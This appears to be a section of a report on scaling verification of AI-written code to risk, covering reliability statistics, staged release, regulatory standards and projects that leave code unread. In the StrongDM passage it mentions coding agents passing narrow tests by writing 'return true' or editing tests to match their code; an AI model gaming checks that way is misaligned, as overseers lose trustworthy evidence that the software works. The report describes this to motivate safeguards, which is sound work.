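The amount of checking needed depends on how much harm a failure could do and whether anybody could undo it. A prototype cut off from real data and money may need almost no checking, while a payment system needs several independent checks and a limit on how much it can lose. No practical amount of testing can show that software is reliable enough if its failure could crash an aircraft, so regulators rely on evidence about how the team built and checked it. Two projects have replaced most human code reading with large sets of automatic checks, but neither has published a defect rate.

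### Chance and harm

Risk is the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. If a change to the shop's help page has a one-in-ten chance of causing an error that costs 20 dollars of staff time, the expected loss is 2 dollars. A change to how the shop stores payment records might have a one-in-1,000 chance of corrupting them, but if the repair would cost 500,000 dollars, the expected loss is 500 dollars. A 50-dollar check that halves the chance of failure reduces the expected loss by 1 dollar for the help page and 250 dollars for the payment records.

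The size of a single loss matters as well as the expected loss, because a small shop could pay 500 dollars every time but might not survive losing 500,000 once. In *What you can't vibe code*, Brikman (2026) names data storage, finance and security as areas where errors are exceptionally expensive. One architect interviewed by Stolze and Strässle said that developers at the same company may not need to understand any line of a short-lived design prototype, but need to understand every statement of a database migration, which moves or restructures stored data.

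### What several checks catch together

Suppose a team's changes contain D defects. Tests catch a share t of them, and review catches a share r of the rest, so D(1 − t)(1 − r) defects escape. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | Defects | Caught by tests | Caught only by review | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review catches half of what tests miss | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
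| Review finds only what tests already found | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Output doubles, and review catches a quarter of what tests miss | 200 | 120 | 20 | 60 |

In the middle row, reviewers might find dozens of defects and feel very useful, but the team would be no safer than with tests alone. In the last row, reviewers catch 20 defects that the tests missed, the same number as in the first row. They are as good at their job as before, but they have twice as much to read, and three times as many defects reach users.

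The tests would have to catch about 87% of the defects, instead of 60%, to get back to 20 escapes with review still catching only a quarter. The doubling is plausible even without AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that defects per line have stayed roughly constant while the code in systems doubles every 42 months on average, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*.

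A team using this formula has to measure r on defects that got past its own tests, which tend to be the difficult ones. In the experiment on Django fixes, the AI reviewers caught at most 55% of such defects. The team should also apply the formula separately to serious defects, since 20 misspelled labels matter less than one refund issued twice.

### How many passing tests are enough?

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the requests it receives. The chance that it handles n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect run, set this chance to 5%:

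(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 refunds without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than one refund in 1,000 fails. Hypothesis tries 100 random lists by default, which would support a bound of only 3% even if the lists resembled real refunds.

The rule works only if the test requests are representative of real ones. If all 3,000 test refunds are on new orders, they provide no information about second refunds. The runs must also be independent, so repeating one test 3,000 times counts as one test. The rule does not apply to security, because an attacker looks for a request that fails, however rare it is among ordinary customers.

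A common requirement for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The requirement is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

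In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined life testing, the traditional method of running a system until it fails. They considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

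They also considered repairing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Using data from six experimental programs, and assuming the trend continued perfectly, they found that removing the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that show up often are found early, so the ones that remain seldom show up. In one system described by Littlewood and Strigini, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long.

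Fast computers can shorten testing for software that handles requests infrequently. If a system receives one request a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's target would take only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls gain nothing from this because they process at least ten inputs a second, but a refund function can be tested on years' worth of refunds in an afternoon. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that once tests run quickly, the main doubt is whether the simulated environment and the program that checks the answers are right. If there is a 1% chance that the tests expect the wrong result, a million passes don't remove it.

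A clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so confidence has to build up again after each repair. A team that merges agents' changes every hour never accumulates much evidence about the current version. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with trusting a method because it has worked before. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about 92%, which is encouraging for a website but far too low for an aircraft. A proof can cover inputs that no test will reach, but only if its assumptions hold.

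### Limiting the harm after deployment

Since some defects will escape, teams also limit how much damage each can do. The number of failures a faulty version causes before someone stops it is the requests per hour, times the share of users who have the new version, times the failure rate, times the hours until the team reacts.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 checkouts an hour and a new version fails on 1% of them. If every customer gets the new version and the team takes two hours to react, 200 checkouts fail. If only 1% of customers get it, about one checkout fails an hour. That is harder to notice, but even if the team takes ten hours to react, only about ten checkouts fail.

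A 1% group makes 2,400 checkouts in a day. If none fail, the 3/n rule suggests that the true failure rate is below about one in 800. A defect that affects one checkout in 10,000 would have a 79% chance of going unseen that day (0.9999^2400 ≈ 0.79). Gradual release therefore protects well against common failures, but much less well against rare, expensive ones.

Rollback stops new failures but doesn't recover money already paid or records already deleted. The old code may also be unable to read data that the new version stored in a different format. Changes to stored data need a backup, and somebody should have practised restoring it.

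Restricted permissions work even when nobody notices the failure. If the shop's payment provider refuses to send more than 5,000 dollars of refunds a day without a second person's approval, the double refund can cost no more than that in a day. The limit must be enforced outside the code that might be wrong. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is interested in this approach, using fixed controls in the surrounding system to limit what AI-written code can do if it proves unsafe or malicious.

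The PCI Security Standards Council sets security rules for card payments. Its *AI Principles* recommend giving an AI system its own credentials, only the access its job requires, and a simple off switch. They also recommend that companies treat the AI as a possible malicious insider when they rehearse their response to an incident. These precautions apply to a coding agent with access to live systems.

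### Prototypes and ordinary business services

No general standard sets out how thoroughly a company must check a prototype or an internal tool, and most official guidance on AI-written code is recent. ITPro reports that in March 2026 the NCSC warned that such code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations. The agency was responding to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and accept what the AI produces, often without reading it closely. According to The Record, the agency's recommendations include AI tools that write secure code by default, checks on the integrity of the models, and more automated review and testing.

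*Managing security risks in vibe coding* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, October 2026) is for everyone who uses or oversees vibe coding, including the people responsible for architecture, compliance and data security. That is a sensible audience, because someone who vibe codes an internal tool may not be a programmer and may not know which company rules apply to it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also places new legal duties on companies that supply software. It covers most products with digital elements, including software sold on its own, but generally not websites. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test and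 review their security regularly, though the law doesn't require a person to read each line of code.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies, through each member state's laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the shop's excess refunds. A court can presume a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, so companies have a good reason to keep records of their tests, reviews and approvals.

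Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that software written and checked entirely by agents upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. The directive addresses part of this concern, at least for consumers in the EU, by making the manufacturer liable for a defective product whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

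### Payment systems

For card payments, the PCI Security Standards Council goes further than general guidance on AI-written code. Its guidance allows AI to create, test and deploy software, but says companies should not automate the entire process and a person should remain responsible for it. AI should not give management-level approval, because it can't accept responsibility, but it can supply information for the decision and carry out the work afterwards.

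These principles are advice, except that companies using AI must still meet the council's existing standards, which cover secure development, access, logging and change approval. The amount of human involvement can vary. For security patches, a company's risk analysis might justify anything from a blanket approval to separate approval for every machine. Some firms are stricter. The security company atsec requires its employees to review all AI-generated output in detail, including code, according to the council's interview series *The AI Exchange*.

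The council's rules mainly protect card data. A shop could follow them all and still refund 120 dollars on a 100-dollar order, so a payment system also needs checks on the amounts, such as a daily comparison of refunds with payments.

### Aircraft and medical software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. It sets the amount of checking by the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
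|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

The Level A rule is stricter than ordinary coverage. The corrected refund function refuses a request if the amount is zero or less, or if it is more than the remaining balance. To show that each condition matters, a team needs to test a valid refund, a negative refund, and a refund that exceeds the balance, such as the second of two 60-dollar refunds on one order.

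The faulty function contains only one comparison, so the two original tests would satisfy even the Level A coverage rule. At the higher levels, DO-178C also requires somebody other than the author to carry out many of the checks. Teams must write tests from the requirements and trace each requirement to its code and tests, so a requirement about the total of all refunds would lead to a test that exposes the defect. If nobody wrote that requirement, the defect could still get through.

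Under DO-178C, an agent can write code if the team verifies it as fully as any other code. If a tool replaces one of the checks and nobody verifies its output, the tool must be qualified. A language model would be hard to qualify because it can give different answers to the same question. In 2021, a task force led by EASA and the FAA, the European and US aviation regulators, published twenty criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C.

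DO-178C doesn't require teams to estimate how often their software will fail. It says that the available methods for predicting this did not give results "in which confidence can be placed", a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the previous edition for requiring an extremely low failure rate and then accepting evidence that can't establish it. They consider good practice a reasonable way to get good software, but see little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. Some engineers they respect disagree, and think that putting numbers on design faults encourages self-delusion.

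IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, requires teams to assume that the software will fail and to classify it by the harm that could follow, after allowing for protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on a drug pump's flow. Software is in Class A if no unacceptable risk of harm remains, Class B if the harm could be a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could be serious injury or death. Class C requires a detailed design for each software unit, in addition to the architecture and unit checks required for Class B.

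This approach is useful for AI-written code in general, because a team rarely knows how likely an agent's code is to fail but can usually work out what would happen if it did.

### Projects whose code nobody reads

The best-known project of this kind belongs to StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), written by the company's technology chief, describes a small team, started in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review the code. The team decides what the software should do, and agents write and check it until it meets that description.

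Ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing "return true" or by changing the test to match its code. The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, descriptions of what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judged the results. The team measured success by "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

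To run the scenarios safely, agents built working imitations of six services the software connects to, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The imitations were meant to work with the popular client libraries for the real services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

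These are serious safeguards, but they have the weakness that Littlewood and Strigini identified. If the imitation of Okta removes users differently from the real service, every scenario can pass while a dismissed employee keeps access. An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A satisfaction score of 99% would be excellent for a tool that drafts messages, but alarming for one that grants permissions if some of the remaining 1% gave access to the wrong people.

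McCarthy does not report on defects or security incidents, or compare the code with reviewed code. The team has released some software, including a program for storing AI conversations that has about 32,000 lines of code. These releases show that the method can produce substantial products, but not how reliable they are. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, and Willison finds the approach much less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per person.

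The argument for leaving the code unread is clearer for a smaller project. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser that splits computer commands into their parts. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. If the parser makes a mistake, Netclaw may run a command that nobody approved. Stannard rarely reviews the code, although thousands of installations depend on it.

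Stannard gives three reasons. First, the parser has a narrow job, and when a command is too complex to analyse, it refuses and warns the program that called it. Second, checking is quick. Thousands of example commands with known correct results run in under a minute, and all of them run again after every change. Third, feedback is quick. Stannard tries each new version in Netclaw, looks for commands it wrongly approved or questioned, and adds them to the examples. He spends his own time on the specification and the examples, and on checking that the result is easy for other programmers to use.

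Stannard says that regressions still happen, but doesn't say how many, how serious they were or whether any led to a wrongly approved command. The original examples are a good sample of everyday work because they came from commands that AI models had issued in normal use, but they don't represent well what an attacker might try. Refusing to analyse difficult commands is probably the most important protection, since it turns many possible mistakes into requests for human approval.

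Stannard doesn't recommend the approach for most software, and he advises people to read most AI-written code. Applications with user data, passwords and outside connections take much more effort to check. StrongDM's product has all three, so its success would be stronger evidence than Stannard's that code can go unread, if the company published the results.

### Minimum safeguards

The table below sets the minimum checking for each kind of software. "Evidence" means experiments have shown the safeguard catching or preventing defects in AI-written code. Whether to require it at a given level of risk is still a judgement, because no study has compared the same safeguards across levels of risk.

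| Safeguard | Prototype | Ordinary business service | Payment system | Aircraft or medical software | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to real data, money or live systems | Always | During development | During development | During development | Judgement |
| Written rules for what must never happen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, traced to code and tests | Some evidence |
| All existing tests after every change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
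| Some tests that the coding agent can't change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some evidence |
| AI review of every change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in addition to required checks | Evidence |
| Human review | No | Changes to stored data, access or money | Every change that can affect payments | Every change, by someone other than the author | Judgement |
| Random tests or proofs of the main rules | No | Optional | Yes | Wherever practical | Evidence |
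| Gradual release, monitoring and practised rollback | No | Yes | Yes | Only if other protection prevents serious harm | Judgement |
| Limits enforced outside the new code | No | For destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Judgement |
| Compliance with the industry's standard | No | Where one applies | Yes | Yes | Judgement, and often a legal or contractual duty |

Running every test has the strongest evidence, which comes from two separate experiments in which agents built on their own code. The evidence for AI review comes mainly from one large benchmark of real bugs. The evidence for written rules is weaker because it comes from telling agents about defects that were already known.

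Human review is the hardest entry to settle. People catch some defects that AI reviewers miss, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevents in a payment system that already has all the other safeguards. Requiring human review there is a cautious choice, based on how much a mistake could cost and how hard it is to get money back. The case for gradual release and outside limits rests on simple arithmetic and long experience rather than on experiments with AI-written code.

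A team should choose the column based on what a change can do, whatever the product is called. For example, changing only the colour of the button on the refund page belongs under ordinary business software, while a prototype that holds the password to the shop's payment account belongs under payment systems until someone removes the password.
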